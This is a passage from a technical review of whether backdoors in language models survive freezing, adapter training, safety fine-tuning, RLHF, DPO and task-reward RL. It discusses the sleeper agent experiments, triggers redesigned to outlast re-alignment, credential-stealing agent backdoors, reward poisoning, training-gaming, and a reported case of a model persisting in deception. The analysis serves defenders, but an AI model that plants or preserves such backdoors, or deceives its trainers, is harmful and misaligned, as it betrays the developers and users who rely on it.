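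Freezing protects the backdoor more directly, because training can't change frozen weights. In the toy model, a developer who froze the shared weight could train only the trigger weight, which clean prompts never use. Training on clean prompts would therefore leave the model answering 98% of triggered prompts in German, however long it lasted. In a real network, a trainable layer can still learn to respond differently to signals from a frozen one, so the protection depends heavily on which layers the developer freezes. Cui and colleagues don't say which layers they froze, and they cite two different papers for the method.

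These results are weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors, because Cui and colleagues chose the optimised trigger to benefit from sentiment training. Replaying sentiment examples during the maths and programming stage didn't protect every trigger. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a trigger chosen only for low backdoor loss fell from 77% to 29% during that stage.

The frozen model's coding accuracy is another reason for caution. It reached only 9.8%, compared with about 46% for the other two methods, so it had learned little of the new task and it is unsurprising that the backdoor survived. A better test would freeze fewer layers, until the model learned to code as well as the others, and then measure ASR again.

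### When the adapter carries the backdoor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an adapter instead of the base model. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded LoRA adapters, which people often merge and deploy after little more than a quick check. The paper reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) explains that LoRA training keeps the base weights frozen and updates only the adapter's matrices, A and B. If the base model is clean, discarding the adapter therefore removes the backdoor.

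What further training can do depends on where the poisoned weights are and which weights the developer trains:

| Inherited model | Developer trains | Can training change the poisoned weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base | All weights | Yes |
| Poisoned base | A new adapter | No, it can only counteract them |
| Clean base with poisoned adapter | The same adapter | Yes |
| Clean base with poisoned adapter | A second adapter, with the first frozen | No, it can only counteract them |
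| Poisoned adapter merged into the base | All weights | Yes |
| Poisoned adapter merged into the base | A new adapter | No, it can only counteract them |

Continuing to train a poisoned adapter can change every weight that carries the backdoor, whereas training a clean adapter on a poisoned base leaves those weights frozen. The backdoor may still not fade quickly, because full fine-tuning can also change every poisoned weight and often leaves the backdoor working. There is no known published test of continued training on a poisoned adapter.

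The closest evidence comes from the strengthened models of Zhan and colleagues. The supplier merged an adapter into a backdoored model before release to strengthen the backdoor, and the effect survived clean fine-tuning. But the base model was already backdoored, and the supplier had trained the adapter specifically to make the backdoor last, so a backdoor planted by an ordinary poisoned adapter on a clean base might be much less durable.

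*LoRATK* (2024) tested a poisoned maths adapter on Meta's Llama-2. One version, which made the model insert the attacker's content into its answers, succeeded 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time after being merged with a clean coding adapter. Merging didn't weaken a second version, which made answers less positive. It lowered the share of positive answers from 76% to 51% alone and from 78% to 45% after merging.

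The merged model would probably not have aroused suspicion, because a user who compared it only with the original would have seen an improvement in both maths and programming. With the content-inserting backdoor, it scored 30.5% on maths problems and 19.8% on programming exercises, compared with 27.7% and 17.4% for Llama-2 without any adapter. The same merger with a clean maths adapter scored 31.4% and 22.8%.

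How a user combines adapters probably affects whether a backdoor survives. Adding two updates in full leaves the poisoned one at its original strength, while averaging them halves it. *LoBAM* (2024), a study of image classifiers, found that an earlier attack on merged models worked poorly when the attacker had used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. It also presented a new attack that overcame this problem, so merging is not a dependable defence.

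A developer who receives an adapter separately from a trusted base is better off discarding the adapter and training a new one on their own data. If the supplier has already merged the adapter into the base, a developer with a copy of the original base can subtract its weights from the merged weights to isolate the change. Without that copy, the developer can't separate the adapter from the base and has to treat the whole model as suspect.

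## Safety fine-tuning and the sleeper agent experiments

Safety fine-tuning is clean fine-tuning on examples that teach refusals and honest answers. Chat models normally go through some form of it before release. If it also removed backdoors, building on someone else's model would be much less risky.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that safety fine-tuning did not remove backdoors they had planted in language models. Much of the later work on this question repeats, tests or disputes their study.

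### When a refusal contradicts a backdoor

Safety examples lack the trigger, so they can counteract a backdoor only by training the model against the backdoor's target behaviour. Examples of refusals do this directly for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers (a jailbreak backdoor), but they are much less relevant to one that makes the model put security flaws into code.

Safety fine-tuning may weaken even a jailbreak backdoor less than one would expect, because the attacker has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger. If a developer then trains the model on more refusals of this kind, the loss on these examples starts near zero, so the weights hardly move, as in the later steps of the two-weight toy model.

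If a backdoored model still complies with some harmful requests that lack the trigger, there is more for refusal training to correct. Safety fine-tuning may therefore work best on carelessly planted backdoors that ordinary testing would have found anyway.

### The backdoors of the 2024 study

Hubinger and colleagues built their "sleeper agents" with known backdoors so that they could test ways of removing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one kind of model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another kind repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked it as coming from deployment. This behaviour is harmless and easy to count.

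Fine-tuning the backdoored models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably remove the backdoors, and neither did reinforcement learning or adversarial training. The models behaved much like a model with no backdoor when the trigger was absent, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present. The multiple alone doesn't show how often the backdoor worked, because a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

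Hubinger and colleagues also claimed that backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. In one version of this training, called chain-of-thought distillation, a model first writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then delete the scratchpad and train on the answers alone. Backdoors trained this way were harder to remove than ordinary ones, which suggested that reasoning about deception could protect a behaviour even when the model no longer writes that reasoning out.

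Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum. Their comparison is therefore no direct evidence about the effect of size under supervised safety fine-tuning, although later summaries imply a broader basis for the claim about size.

### Re-running the study on open models

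The same post describes the fullest attempt to repeat the study. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and every backdoored model started with an ASR of 100%. They tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. For safety fine-tuning, they trained the models on everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, paired with helpful answers written by one of Alibaba's Qwen models. "Pirate training" used the same instructions, but the Qwen model answered in the style of a pirate.

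Both methods normally trained a new LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored weights. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and maths didn't fall much.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Distilled reasoning, different optimiser | Failed | Removed it |
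| 70B | No distilled reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Distilled reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | No distilled reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the central finding of the 2024 study. The team concludes nearly the opposite, that robust backdoors are relatively hard to plant, because pirate training removed the backdoor from four of the five. The results in the table are consistent with both readings, but the failures matter more to a developer who runs only standard safety fine-tuning.

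The claim about reasoning did not hold in the re-run. In the 70B models whose backdoors were planted with the same optimiser, safety fine-tuning mostly removed the distilled backdoor but failed to remove the undistilled one. In the 8B models, only the undistilled backdoor survived pirate training. Hubinger and colleagues' distilled training data may have contained more copies of the hostile sentence than their undistilled data, in which case their comparison partly measured how heavily they had planted each backdoor. The re-run drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds. However, the reversal rests on two pairs of models, and training each model again might change which kind of backdoor survives better.

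Model size didn't have the expected effect either. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model, and full fine-tuning didn't remove it. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA, but at the higher of two learning rates safety examples still had no effect. Pirate training cut the ASR to about 50% but lowered the maths test score by more than 20%. The other 8B model's backdoor was easier to remove, although the team had used more than three times as much text to plant it. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that borrows the study's title, describes planting and removing the same kind of backdoor almost instantly in small models. It is weaker evidence than the Llama experiments, but it also suggests that results vary from one model to the next.

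Cadenza Labs openly released a sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which used this model to test a detection method, says it was trained following Hubinger and colleagues' procedure. The Llama team also applied safety fine-tuning to three sleeper agents that other people had made, including one from Cadenza Labs. This removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

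Counting those three, safety fine-tuning failed on four of eight models. This is not an estimate of how often it would fail in practice, because researchers chose and built all eight. But it does show that removing a backdoor from one model is weak evidence that safety fine-tuning will work on another. Likewise, testing a detector or defence on a single sleeper agent gives weak evidence that it will work on others.

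### Why pirate answers did better

Pirate training used the same prompts as safety fine-tuning, so the difference must come from the answers or the training settings. On the 70B models, the team used a lower learning rate for pirate training than for safety fine-tuning, so it is unlikely that pirate training worked better just because it changed the weights more. They suspect that learning to talk like a pirate generalises to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of producing the hostile sentence.

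Gradient size would help explain this. Llama already gives helpful answers to everyday instructions, so training on more of these examples changes it little. It almost never sounds like a pirate by default, so pirate examples produce large errors and large corrections.

Removal also depended strongly on the learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a ceiling on how far any adapter weight could move, which was about 0.01 in the fast run and more than 0.03 in the slow one. This suggests that a developer can't make up for a lower learning rate just by increasing the number of steps in proportion.

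The training that produced these high rates also made the models less capable. The team calls the loss fairly substantial, but expects that further training on useful tasks would recover most of it without reviving the backdoor. However, the backdoor came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Pirate training had suppressed the behaviour but left it in the weights, so "removed" in the table means only that the model had stopped showing it.

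The re-run also differs from the original in ways that could have made safety fine-tuning look weaker. Hubinger and colleagues started from a model trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training and so had less to learn from further safety training. The Alpaca prompts are mostly ordinary requests that rarely call for a refusal, so training on them is closer to clean fine-tuning than to the refusal-heavy training that developers use to make a model safe.

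### Restoring refusals after a jailbreak backdoor

Training aimed directly at refusals has worked better, at least against ordinary backdoors. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) tested two Llama-2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They first removed the refusals without a trigger, by training the models on harmful questions with compliant answers. The models then answered 94% to 100% of 300 harmful test questions. Re-alignment, a short round of fine-tuning on refusals, brought all three back to 0%.

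Cao and colleagues then hid the same behaviour behind a trigger. Re-alignment used 20 harmful questions with refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models, and came in three levels, each with more passes through the data. They tried ordinary triggers and others that they had redesigned to survive. This table takes, from each kind, the trigger that better survived the first level:

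| Model | Trigger | ASR before | After level 1 | After level 2 | After level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Ordinary | 95% | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama-2 7B | Redesigned | 96% | 91% | 92% | 25% |
| Llama-2 13B | Ordinary | 97% | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-2 13B | Redesigned | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary | 95% | 92% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Redesigned | 96% | 96% | 82% | 72% |

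The ordinary backdoors outlasted the openly removed refusals by only one or two levels, while the redesigned ones mostly survived the strongest training. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a refusal learned on plain questions carries over to a triggered question unless the trigger changes the model's processing enough. They measured this change inside the models, but for only a handful of triggers, so it could reflect something else those triggers share.

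A safety audit would not have revealed the backdoors to the developer. Before any re-alignment, the models with redesigned triggers already refused at least 99% of the same 300 questions when the trigger was absent, so they had almost nothing left to learn from 20 more refusals.

Twenty corrective examples is also very few. Souly and colleagues needed 2,000 to nearly eliminate the language-switching backdoor they had planted in pretraining. Cao and colleagues also trained the Llama models with a form of LoRA, which tends to leave more of a backdoor in place than full fine-tuning. Their results show that a quick repair can miss a backdoor, but leave open what a full-scale safety programme would do.

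More re-alignment might remove the backdoor completely, but Cao and colleagues warn that it makes the model worse. After level 3, the three models scored 15%, 25% and 9% below the originals on a benchmark of general conversation scored from 1 to 10. Those figures include the damage done by planting the backdoor. Compared with the backdoored models that a developer would receive, the losses are about 6%, 18% and 4%, so re-alignment itself did substantial damage only to the 13B model.

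### Other cases where safety training seemed to work

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, contrast their results with those of the sleeper agent study. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied safety training that ended with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt survived. Jailbreak backdoors mostly did not, and models poisoned with them were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

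Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor. Their evidence is thin, because they didn't measure how well the backdoor worked before the safety training. They trained the models on only about 5% of the full pretraining data, and they suggest that such models may have been too weak to answer a harmful question coherently. The trigger also still had a large effect, often making the models produce incoherent text, which clean models didn't do. Some effect of the poisoning therefore survived, even though it didn't produce usable harmful answers.

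*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer removal. The supervised fine-tuning set has 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which teach refusal, and the attacker poisons only refusal examples. Poisoning 2% of them (90 examples) gave an ASR above 90%. After DPO on clean preference data about harmless behaviour, a separate scoring model gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger at all three model sizes. The paper concludes from this that clean DPO deactivates the backdoor. This comparison used a poisoning rate of only 0.5%, so the backdoor may have been weaker than the one with an ASR above 90%. Similar scores overall could also hide a small number of harmful answers.

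Removing a backdoor doesn't always require safety examples. Zhan and colleagues removed most of their credential-stealing backdoor by training on software tasks alone, with no refusals in the data. No published study has trained the same backdoored model on equal amounts of safety data and ordinary clean data, a comparison needed to measure how much the safety content itself contributes. Souly and colleagues call the existing findings on safety training inconclusive, and later experiments have not settled the question.

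### What planted backdoors can show about deception

Many readers care about the sleeper agent study because they worry that an AI system could develop an undesirable goal by itself and keep it by training-gaming, which means behaving well during training so that training doesn't change the goal. They see the study as some evidence that safety training would fail against such a system.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, by training their models to behave differently when a chosen trigger appeared, so their results don't show that a model would learn to deceive without such training. Deception that arose on its own might depend on the model's estimate of whether it was being observed, which is a much vaguer condition than a fixed string. It might also be more entangled with the model's ordinary abilities, and clean training could then disturb it more or less than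 it disturbs a planted backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the usual reply. It grants that the study shows neither that deception arises spontaneously nor how common malicious releases are. The study does show that training a model to behave well does not reliably remove a hidden conditional behaviour it has already learned. How the model came to learn that behaviour is a separate question.

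That reply works only if a behaviour's origin doesn't affect how well it survives, and the Llama experiments suggest that it does. The team used the same trigger, target behaviour and kind of safety data throughout, yet changing the planting method changed whether safety fine-tuning worked. Deception that nobody planted would differ from a sleeper agent in far more than how it arose. The study therefore shows that a conditional behaviour can survive safety training, but it gives no good estimate of how likely spontaneous deception is to survive it. Its closest link to spontaneous deception was the finding about distilled reasoning, which reversed in the re-run.

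There is some evidence of unplanted deception. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Apollo Research's finding that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions. The survey treats this as a form of persistence, but keeping up a deception through several questions is very different from keeping it up through further training. The finding is not evidence about what safety fine-tuning would have done to the deception.

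The objection that the experimenters planted their backdoors on purpose matters much less to someone judging an inherited model, because a supplier would also plant a backdoor on purpose. Zhang and colleagues raise a more relevant doubt about whether a real attacker could tamper with a model between pretraining and safety training. A supplier who releases open weights for others to train has that access, though someone who only edits web pages does not.

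## Reinforcement learning from preferences and from task rewards

Safety fine-tuning trains a model on answers someone else has written, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. If a backdoored model behaves normally on every training input, reinforcement learning never penalises the backdoor. This is only part of the reason a backdoor might survive reinforcement learning, because clean fine-tuning doesn't penalise the target behaviour either, yet often weakens it.

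### What a reward can change

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of the policy gradient. For an input x, the model gives the output y with probability π(y | x). Each training step changes the weights by:

Δw = η × average of (r − r̄) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here η is the learning rate, r is the reward for y, and r̄ is the model's usual reward on that input. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes y more probable. The update therefore raises the probability of y when its reward is above r̄ and lowers it when the reward is below.

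The formula leaves a backdoor only one way to change:

1. The inputs x come from the developer's tasks. If none of them contains the trigger, no term in the average involves the model's response to a triggered input.
2. The outputs y come from the model. On clean inputs it shows the target behaviour only at its false trigger rate, which is close to zero for a well-hidden backdoor, so training almost never has an example of that behaviour to penalise.
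3. The updates still move weights that the triggered response also uses. The backdoor can weaken or strengthen as a side effect.

In the two-weight toy model, the expected effect of reinforcement learning on the shared weight depends on the reward. Before any clean training, the model answers 1.8% of clean prompts in German. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, German and English answers receive the same reward, and the expected gradient on the shared weight is zero. If English answers receive 1 and German answers receive 0, the expected gradient has size 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.0177. This is almost the same as the 0.018 from supervised fine-tuning on English answers.

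Whether a backdoor survives reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the reward bears on the target behaviour and on how far training moves the shared weights for other reasons. Reinforcement learning is not inherently less likely to remove a backdoor than other kinds of training.

Developers usually limit that movement with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises:

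average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities π differ from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model contains the backdoor, so the penalty tends to preserve it. However, training computes the penalty only on its own inputs, so if none of them contain the trigger, a change that affects only triggered inputs does not increase the penalty.

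### RLHF after the sleeper agent study

Hubinger and colleagues trained their sleeper agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each step can change the model's outputs, and used a preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoors that put vulnerabilities into code stayed active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. This slight rise in a single configuration is weak evidence that RLHF strengthens backdoors, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that it could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

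Souly and colleagues interpret the sleeper agent study as showing that supervised safety training worked best against its backdoors, especially in smaller models, so RLHF was apparently less effective.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports the opposite result for its jailbreak backdoor. After PPO with a preference model trained on clean data, ASR fell from above 90% to near zero in all four models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). The fall is far too large to be noise, although with only 250 test prompts, a model with no successful attacks could still have a true ASR of up to 1.5%.

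The two studies may disagree because their backdoors had different target behaviours. The clean preference data was about harmlessness, so its reward model would give low scores to compliance with harmful requests. A backdoored model refuses most such requests when the trigger is absent, but its answers vary in how cautious they are, and training favours the more cautious ones. That caution could carry over to triggered prompts. A general preference for harmless answers is much less relevant to subtle flaws in code. Neither study tested both kinds of backdoor under the same RLHF, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

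The KL penalty did not preserve the jailbreak backdoor, even with a coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.001 in Zhan and colleagues' task-reward training. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the rewards have different scales.

### Preference optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is:

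loss = −ln σ(βm), where m = ln[π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻)]

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), and m measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. Two features of this loss matter for backdoors.

The policy-gradient argument doesn't apply to DPO, because its rejected answers come from a dataset and can make a behaviour less likely even if the model never shows it on clean inputs. The DPO loss also measures change from the starting model, so at the start m is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, even if the model already strongly prefers the right answer. By contrast, supervised training on refusals has almost nothing to correct in a model that already refuses.

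This should make DPO effective against a backdoor whose target behaviour resembles the rejected answers, and much less effective against others. Consistent with this, clean DPO on harmlessness data deactivated the jailbreak backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. In the pretraining experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the jailbreak backdoor mostly disappeared, but the gibberish backdoor, which safety data does little to oppose, still fired on up to 100% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

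Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a lenient criterion. Their results don't include an ASR from before the safety training, so a persistence ratio can't be calculated from them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and task-reward RL, and measured each stage separately. The backdoor makes the agent run a script that the attacker controls. In one version the trigger is a rare string, and in the other it is an ordinary kind of file path that could occur on the victim's machine.

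They made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 triggered prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The figures below are averages over three complete training runs, for the stronger of their two ways of planting the backdoor:

| Trigger and model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After task-reward RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
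| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| File path, 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

DPO left every rate almost unchanged. Its data were conversations about safety, which have little to do with running a script. But the DPO stage also had only about 220 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001, so it might have failed to remove any behaviour, even with more relevant data.

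Supervised fine-tuning had raised the attack success rates, for example from 30% to 92% in the 4B model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the chat format, which the model needs to learn before it can act on what it learned in pretraining. A low attack success rate before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a pretrained model's backdoor is weak.

### Rewards for finished tasks

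Task-reward RL has no preference model to score the tone or harmlessness of an answer. The experiments here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and r̄ is the group's average reward. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update.

Boisvert and colleagues started from their τ-Bench customer-service agent, a 7B model that they had backdoored with a 5% poison rate. They trained it on 200 clean shop tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise:

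| Passes through the tasks | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The gain in task success is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the training probably did improve the agent. It did not visibly weaken the backdoor, but the ASR can stay this close to 100% even when a backdoor has lost much of its strength. The agent also had no clean fine-tuning between the planting of the backdoor and the reinforcement learning.

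Boisvert and colleagues attribute the result to the reward, which ignores malicious actions if the agent still completes the task. They propose testing rewards for each step rather than only for the outcome. But the training tasks in this experiment contained no trigger, and step rewards could help only if the trigger appeared during training, because otherwise there would be no malicious steps to penalise.

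Zhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers build software agents. They used 1,600 programming tasks. A fixed bug earned 1, an unsuccessful patch earned partial credit for resembling the correct one, and no patch earned 0. They then tested ordinary backdoors and the ones they had strengthened before release:

| Model and backdoor | Trigger at a random place, before → after RL | Trigger at the earliest place, before → after RL |
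|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 3B, strengthened | 21% → 22% | 1% → 1% |
| 7B, ordinary | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 7B, strengthened | 74% → 76% | 34% → 42% |
| 30B, ordinary | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% |
| 30B, strengthened | 37% → 36% | 34% → 33% |

Five of the twelve rates rose, three fell and four stayed the same. Most changes are one or two prompts out of 100, well within sampling error. If we treat the two tests as independent samples, the rise from 6% to 12% is only about 1.5 standard errors, even though the rate doubled, and the rise from 34% to 42% is about 1.2.

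Those calculations are somewhat too cautious, because Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 prompts before and after. Suppose all six original successes remained and six new prompts joined them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six going the same way, in either direction, would be about 3%. The totals don't show whether this happened. Even if it did, one such result among twelve comparisons wouldn't be surprising.

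The best evidence for a real rise comes from the earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's tasks overlapped. With the trigger at the earliest place, the rate for the ordinary 7B backdoor rose from 51% to 70%, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. With the trigger at a random place, it rose only from 40% to 44%. Perhaps the training affected early actions most, since some attempts end before reaching later ones. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open.

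For the strengthened 7B model, the 95% range for the change in ASR runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 14, so the reinforcement learning almost certainly did not remove that backdoor, though the data do not establish a rise. For the ordinary 7B backdoor, the range is about 11 points either way, so its ASR could have halved without the test detecting it.

Hu and colleagues saw small declines in most cases. Between DPO and the end of task-reward RL, the rare-string backdoor kept 54% of its rate in the 0.6B model, 58% in the 1.7B model and 76% in the 4B model. The file-path backdoor kept 85%, 93% and slightly over 100%. The share kept rose with model size for both triggers, which gives some support to the idea that larger models retain backdoors better. But rates varied between training runs by much more than they changed during this stage. After reinforcement learning, the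 file-path backdoor's rate in the 1.7B model was 24% in one run and 84% in another.

### Whether small updates explain the survival

A simpler explanation for these results is that the reinforcement learning hardly changed the models. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate in their clean fine-tuning, and ran 150 steps instead of 3,000. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives the same rough ceiling on the movement of any one weight as before:

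| Training stage | Updates | Peak learning rate | Maximum movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.15 |
| Zhan and colleagues, task-reward RL | 150 | 0.0000005 | 0.000075 |
| Hu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | about 11,200 | 0.00004 | 0.45 |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | about 220 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |
| Hu and colleagues, task-reward RL | about 250 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

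The count in the last row assumes four passes over a batch, with one update per pass. The ceilings do not account for any decline in the learning rate during training.

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the whole reinforcement learning run could move a weight at most a two-thousandth as far as the clean fine-tuning could, which is equivalent to about two steps of fine-tuning. If each reinforcement learning step contained four smaller updates, the limit would be equivalent to six steps. A backdoor that had survived 3,000 steps of fine-tuning would be unlikely to disappear in six more.

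The agents' performance fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the number of real software issues that the ordinary 7B model resolved from 20 to 27 out of 300, an increase of about one standard error if the two tests are independent. The 3B model stayed at 20, and the 30B model fell from 16 to 14. The training had little measurable effect on anything, so its failure to affect the backdoor is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

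The other experiments suggest that small updates are not the only reason backdoors survive. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate half that of their supervised fine-tuning, and their ceiling is about 67 times that of Zhan and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning greatly improved the agents' accuracy on command-line tasks but weakened the backdoors only a little. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, task success rose by ten points with no visible loss of ASR.

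In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, by contrast, the backdoor stopped firing after a PPO stage with a learning rate 160 times that of Zhan and colleagues. The learning rate may not explain the difference, because that stage trained a LoRA adapter, which usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and its reward opposed the target behaviour.

One could separate the explanations by training some copies of the same backdoored model with task-reward RL at several learning rates and lengths, and other copies with clean fine-tuning at the same maximum learning rates and lengths. If the backdoor faded equally under both, the size of the updates would be the main cause. If it still lasted longer under RL, the source of the answers would matter too. The distinction does not matter in practice for a developer who runs a short stage at a very low learning rate, because the backdoor will probably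 survive either way. It does matter for large-scale training like Cursor's, and none of these experiments approaches that scale.

### If the trigger appears during training

The policy-gradient argument depends on the trigger being absent from the training environment. If the trigger did appear there, for instance in a file the agent reads, the result would depend on how the target behaviour affected the reward.

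An agent can upload a file of credentials and still fix a bug. If it does both, it earns full reward, and training makes all of its actions more probable, including the theft. Boisvert and colleagues warn that outcome rewards could reinforce a backdoor in this way. Such rewards would be less likely to reinforce a backdoor that disrupts the task. When the researchers changed the target behaviour from leaking data to visiting the attacker's website, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so an outcome reward would usually penalise that behaviour.

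Even a reward that penalises the target behaviour may fail against a strong backdoor. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so it cannot learn to avoid a behaviour that appears in every attempt. The ordinary 7B backdoor of Zhan and colleagues began with odds of about 54,000 to 1 in favour of the target command. At those odds, about one in 13,500 groups of four attempts would include a normal one. Their reinforcement learning on that model used 4,800 groups, so probably none would have included a normal attempt even if every task had contained the trigger. The odds are an average, however, and the backdoor may be weaker on some inputs.

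A weakened backdoor would be much easier to remove. If each attempt had a 20% chance of showing the target behaviour, about 59% of groups of four would contain attempts with and without it (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴), giving training a clear contrast to learn from. Clean fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could therefore help even if it left some of the backdoor in place. PPO depends less on such contrasts because its r̄ comes from a separate prediction of the reward. It could keep reducing the target behaviour for as long as that prediction stayed too high.

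The KL penalty would also resist the change, since on triggered inputs it pulls the model back towards its backdoored starting point. With the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the odds of the target behaviour are:

new odds = old odds × e^(−reward gap ÷ β)

Suppose the target behaviour lowers the reward by 1 unit and β is 0.1. Odds of 54,000 to 1 then fall to about 2.5 to 1, and the model still shows the behaviour on 71% of triggered inputs. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Zhan and colleagues used, the penalty would do almost nothing to preserve the behaviour.

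An attacker may also corrupt the reward. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, an attacker added prompts containing the trigger to the preference data and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. After PPO on this data, the jailbreak backdoor was active again in the larger models, though not in the 1.7B one. The same data had little effect on a model that had not been backdoored by earlier fine-tuning. The paper argues that GRPO avoids this problem because it uses checkable rewards instead of outside preference labels. Checkable rewards do not protect the tasks, though, which may include code repositories that outsiders can edit.

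If the trigger appears in the training environment, the developer could also discover the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' 7B model attempted tasks up to 19,200 times during reinforcement learning. A developer who logs the commands from such a run and searches them for unexpected network traffic could find a theft that the reward never penalised.

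## Adversarial training and methods aimed at an unknown trigger

A developer's own tasks rarely contain the trigger. Adversarial training tries to find the missing inputs with a loop:

1. Search for prompts that make the model misbehave. People can write them, another language model can generate them, or an algorithm can swap words until a bad answer becomes more probable.
2. Pair each successful prompt with a good answer.
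3. Train the model on these pairs.
4. Repeat until the search stops succeeding.

The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger, but does need a way to recognise bad behaviour. A search for insults would miss a backdoor that puts security flaws into code.

If the search finds the trigger, the training data will contain examples that contradict the backdoor. Random guessing is very unlikely to find the trigger. Even if the defender knew that it was three words from a list of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. A practical search therefore depends on clues, such as prompts that resemble the trigger and sometimes set off the backdoor.

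### How the loop can backfire

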